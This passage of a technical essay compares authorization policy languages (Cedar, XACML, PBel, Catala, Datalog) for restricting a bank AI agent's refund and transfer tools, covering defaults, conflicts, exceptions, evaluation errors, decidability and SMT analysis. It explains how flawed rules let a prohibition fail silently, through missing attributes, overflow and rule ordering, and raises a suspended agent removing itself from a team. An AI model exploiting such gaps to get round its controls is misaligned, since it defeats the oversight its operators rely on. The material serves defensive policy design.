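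An author can also pick the wrong attribute of the right type. The transfer tool takes two accounts as inputs, the source and the destination, and both are text. Suppose R2 mistakenly compares the verified account with the destination. The rule still passes every check, but a caller verified for account B can now have money moved from account A into B with no verification for A. Entity types would catch some such mistakes. If accounts and charges were entities, a comparison between an account and a charge would have the type `False`, and the author would get a warning if the rule could never apply as a result. But entity types wouldn't catch the mistake in R2, because the source and the destination are both accounts.

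Lastly, the data may be false. If a clerk mistypes an account's refund limit, the value still has the right type and the engine applies it, just as it applies a mistyped limit in a rule. Data may also have the wrong shape, which Cedar catches only if the application uses optional tools to check requests and data against the schema. In an example from Cedar's documentation, the schema requires employees to have a `name` and a numeric `jobLevel`, but the entry for one employee, Rick, has a `firstName` and the job level "admin". A rule that passed validation then fails when the engine applies it to Rick. The documentation calls the schema "a contract between the application and the policies", and by default the application is responsible for supplying data that matches it.

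The contract also has to hold after changes. If the bank renames an attribute, rules that passed last month may fail today, so somebody has to validate them again.

### Optional or mandatory checks

Validation is optional in Cedar, which will evaluate a rule that has never passed the validator. The operator guide contrasts this with Java, whose compiler rejects a program containing the comparison `1 == "hello"`, even in a branch that never executes. Optional validation lets authors start without a schema and use some useful rules that the validator rejects. For example, if a tool delivers an amount as the text "12.25", a rule can convert it to a decimal at run time. The validator doesn't allow this conversion because the text might not always be a number.

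Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, lets policy authors decide for each rule whether to attach schemas. *Type Checking*, from an older version of Open Policy Agent's documentation, shows how to do this with annotations. In its example, a rule about Alice has schemas and a nearly identical rule about Bob has none, so the checker could catch a misspelt field in the first rule but miss it in the second.

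The bank has a strong reason to make validation mandatory, because the mistakes it prevents are hard to notice in `forbid` rules. If an author misspells an action's name in a `permit`, the agent cannot do its work and somebody complains, but a `forbid` with the same mistake matches nothing, so nobody has a reason to complain. The validator also warns about names that mix alphabets, because even a careful reader can miss a Cyrillic "a" that looks exactly like a Latin one. Validation seems to reject few useful policies. Cutler and colleagues found that the validator accepted every policy in their example applications, though they chose the examples and designed the language. The bank can also enforce validation at deployment. AWS's sample command for adding a rule sets the validation mode to `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, which, as the name suggests, rejects a rule if the validator reports any problem.

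How strict the checks should be is a separate decision. An early version of Cedar's strict validator was designed to accept as many harmless rules as possible, but its results could be baffling. One rule compared a document's owner with either an administrator or the current user. The validator rejected the rule when owners were users, but accepted it when the schema was changed to make owners organizations, even though the comparison then made even less sense. An organization can never equal a user or an administrator, so the validator replaced the comparison with `false` and found no errors in what remained. Cedar's designers changed the validator to reject the rule in both cases. This excluded some valid rules but made the validator's behaviour explainable, and they argued that such rules were probably mistakes anyway.

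### Where the vocabulary comes from

AWS generates the schema from the agent's tool manifest, a machine-readable list of its tools. The manifest uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. Each tool becomes one action, so the rules use the same names as the agent and nobody has to keep a second list up to date.

But a manifest describes how to call the tools, and a compliance rule may depend on other information. `initiate_transfer` takes two strings and a number, which don't show who owns either account. A rule that limits transfers to the customer's own accounts needs an attribute such as `owner`, which the hand-written schema above has and the manifest lacks. Rules about frozen accounts or limits that differ between customers also need attributes missing from the manifest.

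Paralanguage takes its vocabulary from the people who write the policies. One of Zech's examples is Freedit, a social media application that deletes users' viewing history after three days, so it must store a date with every record of a view. A compliance engineer names three concepts (views, database storage and the current time) and writes the policy in those terms. A developer then attaches the names to the right places in the program. If the code changes, the developer can move the names without changing the policy.

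Zech tried this on seven applications, and every policy passed on a compliant version and failed on a non-compliant one. The smaller vocabulary also led to simpler policies. For example, an earlier policy for AtomicServer, a database, had included a condition about the program's internal change records that wasn't needed to catch the bug. The tool's own developers wrote the policies, and Zech had no time for a study with new users, so the thesis doesn't show whether compliance staff could write working policies.

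The bank can combine the two approaches by generating the actions from the manifest and having its compliance team add customers, accounts and their attributes. The names will then fit both the tools and the rules. But the bank's software has to look up the owner, the limit and the frozen status for each request and pass them to the engine, and somebody has to keep that data correct.

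## Deciding how rules combine: defaults, conflicts, exceptions and errors

Rules that are each clear can still be ambiguous together. When the agent tries to refund $800 at 14:10 without a supervisor's approval, R1 permits the refund and R3 forbids it, and neither rule refers to the other. The bank's staff read R3 as a limit on R1, because an approval rule would be pointless otherwise. An engine cannot infer a rule's purpose, so the language has to specify how the two combine.

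The designer of a rule language must decide what the verdict is when no rule applies, when two rules conflict, when a rule has an exception, and when the engine cannot evaluate a rule.

### When no rule applies

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. According to Cedar's documentation, this makes policies easier to understand, because readers only need to know what the rules contain, not what they omit.

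People who write rules for human staff don't have this default in mind. R1 to R5 never mention that the agent may check a caller's identity or ask a supervisor for approval, because no colleague would doubt it. If the author translates only those five rules, Cedar denies every call to `verify_identity` and `request_approval`. The agent can never meet the conditions in R2 and R3, so it can make no transfers and no refunds of more than $500. Calls to `send_message` also fail. So do calls to `file_dispute`, since R5 only forbids some of them and no rule permits the rest. The author has to add a `permit` for each of these four tools.

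The opposite default, which allows whatever no rule forbids, would spare the author this work. But if the bank later gave the agent a tool for closing accounts, the agent could use it freely until someone wrote a rule restricting it.

The default also affects the word "only" in R1. Under Cedar's default, a single `permit` for refunds of up to $2,500 in business hours seems to capture it, because Cedar denies all other refunds. Then the bank adds another rule:

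```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.duplicate };
```

A $400 refund of a duplicate charge at 03:00 satisfies this rule, and R1 cannot block it because a `permit` never blocks anything. If R1 had been written as a general `permit` plus two `forbid` rules, both limits would still hold. The two versions of R1 gave the same verdict on every request before the bank added the new rule, so even a complete comparison at that point would have found no difference.

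Other languages defer the decision. In XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language), a policy language from the standards body OASIS, a rule that doesn't cover the request returns NotApplicable. A whole policy can also return NotApplicable, so another policy can decide.

This matters when an organization merges policies. In *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth give the example of two city libraries. One lets the public into its coatroom, and the other has no coatroom and so no rule about one. If each library treats a missing rule as a denial before the merger, the city has one grant and one denial, and a cautious city denies access. If the city merges the rules first and then applies the default, the public can still enter the coatroom. The bank would face the same problem if its refund and fraud teams kept separate policies, so it should apply the default once, to the combined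 rules.

### When two rules disagree

In Cedar, a `forbid` always beats a `permit`, whatever the order of the rules in the file.

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains why prohibitions override permissions, using the example of a photo-sharing service whose users set their own permissions. Jane lets her friend Alice see an album, forgetting that it contains a private photo of a receipt. The company's `forbid` rule for private photos overrides the permission Jane gave, so Alice can't see the receipt. In the same way, the bank's compliance team can write prohibitions that hold whatever other departments permit.

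XACML leaves the choice to the author, who selects a combining algorithm for each policy. Version 3.0 offers these, among others:

- Deny-overrides: one Deny outweighs any number of Permits.
- Permit-overrides: one Permit outweighs any number of Denies.
- First-applicable: the engine goes down the list and takes the verdict of the first rule that applies.
- Deny-unless-permit: the result is Permit if any rule permits, and Deny in every other case.
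- Permit-unless-deny: the result is Deny if any rule denies, and Permit in every other case.

Ramli, Nielson and Nielson warn that English paragraphs in a standard lead to misinterpretation, so they wrote a formal definition of XACML 3.0. OASIS describes the combining algorithms in both English and pseudocode, and only the pseudocode is binding.

PBel, Bruns and Huth's policy language, has four results, taken from a logic by the philosopher Nuel Belnap: grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. Each can be pictured as a set of votes. "Unspecified" is the empty set, "grant" and "deny" contain one vote each, and "conflict" contains both. The operator ⊕ merges two policies by pooling their votes, so merging "grant" with "unspecified" gives "grant", and merging "grant" with "deny" gives "conflict".

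The table applies these methods to R1, R2 and R3. R1 permits the $800 request, R3 forbids it, and R2 does not apply because it concerns transfers. The last column shows a different request, a $3,000 refund at 14:10 with a supervisor's approval. No rule applies to it because the amount is too large for R1's `permit` and the approval satisfies R3.

| Method | $800, not approved | $3,000, approved |
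|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Deny | Deny |
| XACML, deny-overrides | Deny | NotApplicable |
| XACML, permit-overrides | Permit | NotApplicable |
| XACML, first-applicable, R1 listed first | Permit | NotApplicable |
| XACML, first-applicable, R3 listed first | Deny | NotApplicable |
| XACML, deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| PBel, rules merged with ⊕ | conflict | unspecified |

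The names are easy to misread. Deny-unless-permit allows the $800 refund, because a single Permit overrides every prohibition, although the name suggests Cedar's deny-by-default behavior. To get Cedar's verdicts in XACML, an author can put the rules in a policy that uses deny-overrides and place that policy inside another that uses deny-unless-permit. R3 then overrides R1 in the inner policy, and the outer policy turns NotApplicable into Deny.

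The result of first-applicable depends on the order of the rules. If somebody sorts them by number, R1 moves above R3 and unapproved refunds of up to $2,500 go through, although nobody has edited a rule.

PBel's "conflict" result is useful for finding disagreements, but the bank's software must still perform or refuse the refund. PBel's ↓ operator therefore turns both "conflict" and "unspecified" into "deny". Applied to the merged bank rules, it gives the same verdicts as Cedar. Other policy writers can choose to treat these results differently. Bruns and Huth prove that PBel can express every possible way of combining the four results, including a majority vote among three policies.

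They also define a restricted version of PBel whose grammar rules out conflicts, and compare the grammar to a type system. A policy in this version may still leave gaps, but no request can make it return "conflict", so nobody has to search for conflicts.

A conflict report is more useful when the rules come from different teams than when one team wrote them all. A report on a single team's policy would list many conflicts that the team intended. For example, the bank wants R1 and R3 to conflict on every unapproved refund between $500 and $2,500 in business hours. If two teams wrote their policies without consulting each other, a conflict between those policies is more likely to be one they didn't know about.

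Cedar's engine returns some of this information alongside the verdict, as a list of the rules that determined it. If R3 is on the list, a prohibition stopped the refund, and if the list is empty, no rule applied. The list for a denial leaves out any overridden `permit` rules, so the bank can't tell from it whether there was a conflict.

### Exceptions

In Cedar, an exception to a permission is easier to write than an exception to a prohibition, because a `forbid` overrides any `permit`. Suppose the bank decides that a refund of a duplicate charge needs no approval. Adding the `permit` for duplicates shown earlier doesn't achieve this, because R3 still forbids an unapproved $800 refund of a duplicate. The new rule also allows small refunds at night, which the bank never intended.

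The exception has to go into R3 itself:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 && !context.duplicate }
unless temporal {
  // approval of this charge in the last 30 minutes, as before
};
```

This works, but whoever adds an exception needs permission to edit the prohibition, and exceptions to exceptions make the condition hard to follow. If duplicates need no approval unless the account is under fraud review, the second half of the `when` clause becomes `!(context.duplicate && !context.fraudReview)`. The condition now combines three sentences of the bank's document, and a compliance officer has to separate them again to check it.

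PBel has a priority operator for this purpose. The policy `p > q` gives p's answer unless p has none, in which case it gives q's. Bruns and Huth use it for a hospital where cardiologists inherit the permissions of physicians, except for some tasks that cardiologists shouldn't perform. They put a policy that denies those tasks before the inherited policy, which stays unchanged.

But giving an exception priority can override more rules than intended. If the bank placed a rule granting refunds for duplicates ahead of R3 and R1, the agent could refund a $9,000 duplicate at 03:00, because the engine would stop before reaching R1. The bank wanted only to lift the approval requirement, so "needs no approval" should exempt duplicates from R3 and still let R1 decide. Exceptions written in prose often leave unclear whether they remove one requirement or grant permission outright.

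Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, treats exceptions as part of the general rule's structure. Its basic form is ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. Evaluation starts with the exceptions:

- If exactly one exception gives a result, Catala uses it.
- If none does, Catala checks the condition j. The result is c if j is true, and empty if j is false.
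- If two or more exceptions give a result, Catala reports a conflict and stops.

An exception can have its own exceptions because it can take the same form as the rule it modifies. An exception that evaluates to empty doesn't apply.

Catala can compute amounts and dates as well as verdicts, so it can work out how many approvals a refund needs. Suppose the general rule requires one approval for a refund of more than $500. One exception sets the number to zero for duplicate charges, and another sets it to two for accounts under fraud review. An $800 refund of a duplicate charge needs no approval if the account isn't under review. If it is, both exceptions apply and Catala reports an error. Someone then has to reread the policy and decide whether the fraud rule is an exception to the duplicate rule or the other way round.

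This suits a tax office, which can test its code on sample cases before using it. It suits the bank's agent less well, because the conflict may first turn up while a caller is waiting. The bank would have to treat the error as a denial and repair the rules later. XACML has a similar setting called only-one-applicable, which returns an error if more than one policy covers the request. It is cruder than Catala's check because it does this even if the policies agree.

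The Rei family of policy languages, which also covers duties, states priorities separately from the rules. An author can declare that one rule or policy outranks another, or that prohibitions prevail over permissions in general. The bank could rank the fraud team's policy above the refund team's without editing either. Someone has to make sure the ranking has no cycles, though, because if A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, there is no answer when all three apply.

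### Fixed or selectable precedence

Selectable precedence fits more kinds of text. A statute may put its exceptions first, and a hospital may need some permissions that no prohibition can block. But selectable precedence also makes a rule's effect depend on the rules and settings around it. If the bank moved R3 into a policy that uses permit-overrides, R1 would defeat R3 without any change to R3's wording. An auditor would have to read everything around R3 to learn whether it blocks anything.

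With Cedar's fixed precedence, the auditor can read a `forbid` on its own, because no other rule can weaken it. But a `permit` such as R1 doesn't show on its own that the agent may issue a particular refund, since a `forbid` elsewhere may block it.

Standards bodies still let users choose how rules combine. ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) retains selectable combining algorithms, as does OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a successor to XACML that also lets users define their own. Familiar syntax doesn't guarantee the usual precedence. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that uses Cedar conditions but in which a `forbid` wins only "under the configured evaluation priority".

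Fixed precedence suits R1 to R5 better because most of them are prohibitions or prerequisites, their exceptions are shallow, and the bank gains more from prohibitions that nobody can override by accident. A benefits statute with exceptions four levels deep would be hard to write in Cedar but fairly natural in Catala.

### When the engine cannot evaluate a rule

A rule can also fail during evaluation, for instance because it reads data that the request doesn't contain. Cedar skips the failed rule and decides using the others. This is safe for a `permit`, which then grants nothing, but skipping a `forbid` can allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

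*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a post on the blog One Cloud Please, shows how this can happen with a rule about an administrators' network. The bank could make the same mistake if it decided that the agent may issue refunds only on recorded calls:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { context.recorded };
```

If the phone software adds `recorded: true` to the context when it records a call and adds nothing otherwise, the rule never blocks a refund. On a recorded call, the `unless` condition is true, so the rule doesn't apply. On an unrecorded call, the case the rule was written for, evaluating the rule fails because the `recorded` attribute is missing. Cedar then skips the rule, and R1 permits a $400 refund.

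This is consistent with the proofs about Cedar. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` evaluates to true, but this `forbid` evaluates to an error.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which a rule fails. They decided against it because adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones could make an application deny everything. That danger exists for a rule that covers all actions. But Cedar checks a rule's scope before its conditions, and the scope check can't fail, so a faulty rule about refunds would block only refunds. A failed `permit` is harmless, so the engine could treat only failed `forbid` rules as if they applied. This would still stop the bank's refunds after a typing error, and for some businesses an outage does more harm than a few wrong approvals.

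XACML can express that middle course because it tracks which verdict a failed rule might have returned. Under deny-overrides, a failed prohibition together with a Permit gives Indeterminate, XACML's result for errors. If the author has put this policy inside one that uses deny-unless-permit, the final verdict is Deny. A failed permission next to a working one still gives Permit. Deny-overrides inside deny-unless-permit therefore matches Cedar when every rule works, but is stricter when a prohibition fails. Permit-overrides doesn't protect against a failed prohibition, because R1's Permit overrides the error. PBel has no result for errors. Its conditions are true or false of every request, so whoever supplies them has to deal with missing data first.

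Another vendor changed its engine because of this problem. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, describes how failed prohibitions in the Cerbos engine silently widened access. Since August 2026, Cerbos has offered a strict mode that denies the affected action when a condition fails, while the rest of the policy works as usual. The mode is off by default, so existing customers have to know about the problem to be protected from it. A Micro Focus access product lets the author of each condition choose the result when that condition fails, and Micro Focus' *Result on Condition Error Value* warns that the wrong setting can allow what the policy should deny. The manual adds that the logic is harder to follow with "if not" conditions, like the one in the recorded-call rule.

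In Cedar, the author can repair that rule by testing for the attribute first:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { context has recorded && context.recorded };
```

For an unrecorded call, the condition is now false, so the rule applies and Cedar denies the refund. The validator requires this test only if the schema declares `recorded` as optional.

The same test has the opposite effect in a `when` clause. Suppose a rule forbids refunds `when { context has fraudAlert && context.fraudAlert }`. If the fraud service is down and sends nothing, the condition is false and the refund goes through, this time without an error. An author who wants to block refunds during an outage has to write `if context has fraudAlert then context.fraudAlert else true`, but the validator accepts both versions.

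Arithmetic overflow, which validation also misses, can disable a prohibition too. A daily cap might forbid a refund when `context.input.amount + context.refundedToday > 2500`. If the agent asks for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, Cedar's largest integer, and the customer has already had a refund that day, the sum overflows and Cedar skips the cap. R1's own limit would still block the refund, but a `permit` without a limit would allow it. Writing the condition as `context.input.amount > 2500 - context.refundedToday` avoids the overflow for any realistic daily total.

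As a safety net, the bank's software can check the list of errors that Cedar returns with each verdict, and refuse the refund if a prohibition is on it. Some failures leave no error to find. Take a rule that stops suspended agents:

```
forbid (principal in Team::"suspended", action, resource);
```

If the bank's software doesn't load the agent's team membership, Cedar treats the agent as belonging to no team, so the rule doesn't match and the response contains no error. The same happens if the software leaves this rule out when it passes only some of the policies to the engine, which Cedar allows for large collections. The bank can catch such failures with a live test. For example, a test agent in the suspended team could send a daily request that Cedar should deny.

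## Choosing how much the language can express

A daily test like that one checks a single request. To find out whether any suspended agent could ever act, the bank has to analyze the policy itself, and not every policy language allows that. Adding loops, or conditions that begin "for every", lets authors express more kinds of rules. But if the language becomes expressive enough, no procedure can reliably tell whether two policies agree or whether a rule has any effect.

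The engine can still apply such policies because it decides one request at a time. In most languages, this stays easy well past the level of expressiveness at which questions about all requests become undecidable.

### What analysis can tell an author

These are the main questions an analysis tool can answer, with examples from the bank:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Are two policies equivalent? | Somebody merges two refund rules into one. Does any verdict change? |
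| What does a change allow or block? | Which refunds does the new rule for duplicate charges allow that the old rules denied? |
| Can a rule ever apply? | A rule covers refunds of at most $2,500 and more than $3,000. |
| Is a rule redundant? | One rule permits refunds up to $2,500, and another permits refunds up to $1,000. |
| Do the rules contradict each other? | A `forbid` blocks everything that a `permit` allows, so the agent can never use the tool. |
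| Can a rule fail? | The sum in a daily cap can overflow. |

Most of these questions can be answered by comparing sets of requests. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that checks Cedar policies written by a language model, treats a policy as the set of requests it permits. Policy A includes policy B if A permits every request that B permits, and two policies are equivalent if each includes the other. A rule set that permits nothing corresponds to the empty set.

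Many requirements can be written as Cedar policies too, so an author can check rules against a requirement by comparing two policies. Suppose the bank wants to be sure that no refund ever exceeds $2,500. It can write a policy that allows everything else:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
unless {
  action == Action::"issue_refund" &&
  context.input.amount > 2500
};
```

The bank never deploys this policy. The analysis tool only checks whether the policy allows every request that the bank's real rules allow. If the real rules contain the broad `permit` for duplicate charges and no `forbid` caps the amount, the check fails and the tool returns a request that only the real rules allow, such as a $9,000 refund of a duplicate charge.

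### When rights can change hands

The best-known limit on analysis predates today's policy languages. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether the owner of a file on a shared computer can tell who will end up with a right after the owner gives it to somebody.

They modelled the computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table. This one lets an owner share a file:

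```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. Commands contain no loops, but users can run them in any order and as often as they like.

A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it before. Leaks are often harmless; sharing a file, for example, is a leak. To look for harmful ones, the owner would first remove trusted users from the table and then check whether the right can still leak. Harrison and colleagues called the question of whether a right can leak the safety problem, and proved that no procedure can answer it for every table and every set of commands.

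Their proof turns the table into a computer. It uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each instruction has a form such as "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". No procedure can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The access matrix can imitate any such machine:

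1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbols and the machine's states become names of rights. A subject whose cell contains X has the right X to itself, and the subject at the machine's current position also has the right q.
3. Each instruction becomes a command. For the instruction above, the command looks for a subject with the rights q and X to itself, replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives p to the subject on the left.
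4. If the machine moves beyond the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that solved the safety problem could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

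The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without commands that create things, the table has a fixed size and the problem becomes decidable, though Harrison and colleagues showed that it probably still takes exponential time. Safety remains undecidable even if deletion is banned and rights can only accumulate, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

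Harrison and colleagues found a decidable case, in which every command performs only one step. Such a command can create a subject or give it a right, but not both. New subjects therefore start out blank and indistinguishable, and an existing subject can stand in for them. This limits the length of the shortest leaking sequence, so a procedure can try every sequence up to that limit. But the restriction rules out ordinary commands, such as one that creates a file and records its owner, and the researchers called these systems "not terribly realistic".

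In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake that several textbooks had copied from the proof for this case. The proof leaves out commands that delete rights, because deletion supposedly can't help cause a leak. But if every cell already contains the right, adding it again changes nothing, while deleting it and putting it back counts as a leak, because the cell lacked the right just before the last step. They repaired the proof, so the case is still decidable. They also suspect that the original definition was a slip, and that "before" should have meant "at the start". They showed that the general problem is undecidable under that reading too.

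We can still find out whether Joe may read a file today by looking at one cell, and we can still prove things about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to grammars. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet most programming languages have grammars that pass a simple test for being unambiguous. In the same year, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

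Cedar mostly avoids the safety problem because its rules never change anything. Its analysis covers what the rules would allow for any possible data, but not how the data came about. If the bank gave its agent a tool for editing team membership, Cedar's analysis could show whether a member of the suspended team can issue refunds, but not whether a suspended agent could remove itself from the team through a series of calls. That second question is about changing rights, which Harrison and colleagues studied.

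### First-order logic and its tamer parts

Undecidability can also come from the conditions in the rules, even if nothing changes. First-order logic is the standard language for statements about things and their relations, including statements that begin with the quantifiers "for every" or "there is". It is an obvious candidate for a policy language because it has a precise meaning and can express almost any rule in a compliance document.

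In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman write each rule as "for every x, y and so on, if f, then this subject is permitted (or not permitted) to do this action", where f can be any formula. A second set of formulas, the environment, describes the facts. The agent may issue refunds if that permission follows logically from the facts and the rules.

A short argument shows that no procedure can always answer this. Take a formula f that does not mention permissions, and suppose the only rule is "if f, then the agent may issue refunds". Nothing else is known. Writing P for the permission, the question is whether this formula is true in every possible situation:

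(f ⇒ P) ⇒ P

The formula is equivalent to "f or P", where f does not mention P. When f is false, P can be false too, so the formula is always true only if f is always true. A procedure for deciding permissions would therefore also identify every first-order formula that is always true, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

This result concerns a single verdict, on one subject and one action, which is hard to reach because the facts in Halpern and Weissman's environment may be incomplete or include general statements. The procedure therefore has to consider every situation that fits them. Single verdicts are easy for a policy engine because it receives a definite amount, account and time, and only has to check whether the conditions hold for them.

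Halpern and Weissman then looked for a part of first-order logic that is easier to handle. It isn't enough to limit the quantifiers. Even rules that use only "for every" are undecidable if they can contain functions, such as "the supervisor of x", which an author can nest without end. Rules without functions are decidable but can take impractically long. Four other restrictions work better:

- The environment contains only specific facts, such as "account 7731 is frozen", and no general ones, such as "every joint account has two owners".
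- No statement appears in one place and its negation in another, once each rule has been rewritten as a list of alternatives joined by "or".
- No rule says that two things are equal.
- Every variable in a rule also appears in the permission itself.

Under these restrictions, the time to answer a question grows roughly as (E + P × q) log E, where E is the size of the facts, P the size of the rules and q the size of the permission in question. Much of this efficiency comes from the second restriction. Suppose one rule lets Alice cry if she is happy, and another lets her cry if she isn't. Together they always let her cry, although neither does so alone. If no statement appears both plain and negated, such combinations cannot arise, and the procedure can check the rules one at a time.

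The bank's rules break the second restriction, since R1 permits refunds and R3 forbids some of them. Halpern and Weissman propose a language, Lithium, that relaxes all four restrictions. They collected policies from libraries ranging from small public ones to the Library of Congress, and report that Lithium could express them. It could also express substantial parts of American rules on medical privacy and Social Security.

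The bank would still have to rewrite R1 to include R3's approval requirement among its conditions, because in first-order logic a prohibition doesn't override a permission. If R1 permits an $800 refund and R3 forbids it, the rules contradict each other. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that emptying the account is permitted.

Definitions can also increase the number of rules. Halpern and Weissman give the example of a video store where adult members may contact the helpdesk. The example has two states, each with its own age of adulthood, and three kinds of membership. Replacing "adult" and "member" with their definitions turns one rule into 2 × 3 = 6. Halpern and Weissman found that government texts usually have few enough definitions for this to be manageable.

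### Datalog

One of Halpern and Weissman's examples shows why rules that apply to their own conclusions are difficult. If Alice may play, and the boss of anyone who may play may also play, then Alice's boss may play, as may that boss's boss, and so on. Their method would try to derive a separate statement for every length of this chain, and the length has no limit.

Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases, handles such chains easily because it starts with the people it knows about. A bank could use it to work out who is above whom:

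```
above(X, Y) if supervises(X, Y)
above(X, Z) if supervises(X, Y) and above(Y, Z)
```

The second rule is recursive, meaning it uses `above` to define `above`. Suppose Ada supervises Ben and Ben supervises Carl. The first rule puts Ada above Ben and Ben above Carl. The second then puts Ada above Carl. Another round adds nothing, so the evaluation stops. Evaluation always stops because basic Datalog rules cannot add people, and 100 people can form at most 100 × 100 pairs. Relations among more than two things allow more combinations, so complicated rules can be slow. Cutler and colleagues say that evaluating authorization rules typically takes polynomial time, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

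Cutler and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Oded Shmueli that it is undecidable whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same results on every database. Testing the programs on ever larger databases will eventually reveal a difference if there is one, but if the programs are equivalent, the search never ends. Because equivalence is undecidable, there is no general way to calculate when it would be safe to stop.

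People can still prove that particular programs are equivalent, even though no tool can decide this for every pair of programs. For example, a careful reader can quickly see that the second rule above would reach the same pairs if it used `above(X, Y) and supervises(Y, Z)` instead, because it would build the same chains from the other end.

Halpern and Weissman object to Datalog as a policy language for a different reason. Most versions of it cannot distinguish an action that the rules forbid from one they don't mention. Apple's 2004 terms of sale for iTunes, for example, make this distinction, explicitly forbidding some actions and leaving others unregulated.

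### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar's designers chose the language's features to fit the analysis they wanted. They left out general loops, recursion and quantifiers. An author can check whether a set contains a particular value, but cannot apply a condition to each of its members. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule can multiply a number only by a constant. Multiplying two unknown numbers would still be decidable, because Cedar's numbers have 64 bits and so take finitely many values, but it can be very slow for a solver.

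Chains are the one exception, because Cedar's `in` operator follows them through the entity hierarchy. The application supplies each entity's ancestors, and the engine only has to look them up.

These omissions limit what the bank can write. Suppose it wants to block transfers from an account if any linked account is frozen. A Cedar rule can read the list of linked accounts, but it cannot check each account on it. The bank's software has to do that and pass the result to the engine as an attribute, say `context.linkedFrozen`. The rule is then simple, but part of the policy is now in program code. Cedar's analysis treats the attribute as a value that can be true or false, so it cannot detect errors in the code that computes it.

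A language can also express too little. *Brain API* (2026) tested a rule language whose conditions could only compare a field with a fixed value, such as an amount with 2,500. The language could express less than a quarter of Cedar's published example policies, because authorization rules often compare two entities, such as an account's owner and the person making the request. Its verdicts matched Cedar's on 78 of 81 test requests, but Cedar denied 71 of those requests, so a system that denied everything would have matched on 71. The smaller language allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed.

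### From policy to formula

Cedar's analysis tool translates policies into a formula for an SMT solver. Cutler and colleagues call this translator the symbolic compiler. It works in four steps:

1. It replaces the request with unknowns. The amount becomes an unknown 64-bit number, and the account becomes an unknown value of the type `Account`.
2. It replaces the stored data with unknown functions. One function gives each account its attributes, for example, and another gives each agent the set of teams above it. The solver may choose these functions freely, so they stand for all data that match the schema.
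3. It translates each condition into a logical term. The term can be true, false or "error", for instance when a sum overflows.
4. It combines the terms in the way that Cedar combines rules, and adds the opposite of what the author hopes to show.

Suppose somebody rewrites R1's limit as `amount < 2500` instead of `amount <= 2500`. The author hopes that the two versions agree, so the solver gets the formula

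(amount ≤ 2500) ≠ (amount < 2500)

and looks for an amount that makes it true. It finds 2,500. If no amount had worked, the two versions would have been equivalent.

The translation relies on Cedar's types and accepts only rules that have passed the validator, so an author who skips the optional validation cannot analyze the rules.

The hierarchy was the hardest part to translate. In real data, team membership never runs in a circle, but an unknown function can be anything. Take a rule with this condition:

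```
Team::"refunds" in Team::"phone" &&
Team::"phone" in Team::"refunds"
```

A rule that applies only when two teams are each inside the other can never apply. A solver without any laws about hierarchies would still put each team inside the other and report a request to which the rule applies. Two general laws would prevent this false alarm: no team is its own ancestor, and a team inside another is also inside all of that team's ancestors. But both laws need the quantifier "for every team", and such quantifiers make the problem undecidable again. In practice, the solver might run out of time or return "unknown".

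The compiler avoids quantifiers by stating the laws only for the entities that the policy can refer to, which Cutler and colleagues call its footprint. A policy has finitely many expressions, so its footprint is finite too. Here it consists of "refunds" and "phone", and a few specific constraints are enough:

- "Refunds" is not its own ancestor, and neither is "phone".
- If "refunds" is in "phone", then every ancestor of "phone" is also an ancestor of "refunds".
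- The same holds with the two teams swapped.

Now suppose each team is in the other. Then "refunds" is an ancestor of "phone", so by the second constraint it is an ancestor of itself, which the first constraint forbids. The solver correctly finds no solution. Constraints like these, about specific things instead of all things, are called ground constraints.

Teams outside the footprint can still form circles in the solver's answer. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a paper by one of Cedar's designers, shows an example in which a course category called "All" is its own ancestor. Another program repairs such circles before presenting the counterexample. The repair cannot change the verdict, because the policy never uses those parts of the hierarchy.

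Cutler and colleagues describe the result as sound, complete and decidable. For an equivalence check, these words mean the following:

- **Sound:** if the analysis reports that two policies are equivalent, no request and no valid data will ever make them differ.
- **Complete:** if it reports a difference, there really is such a request. There are no false alarms.
- **Decidable:** some procedure can always settle the question, however slowly.

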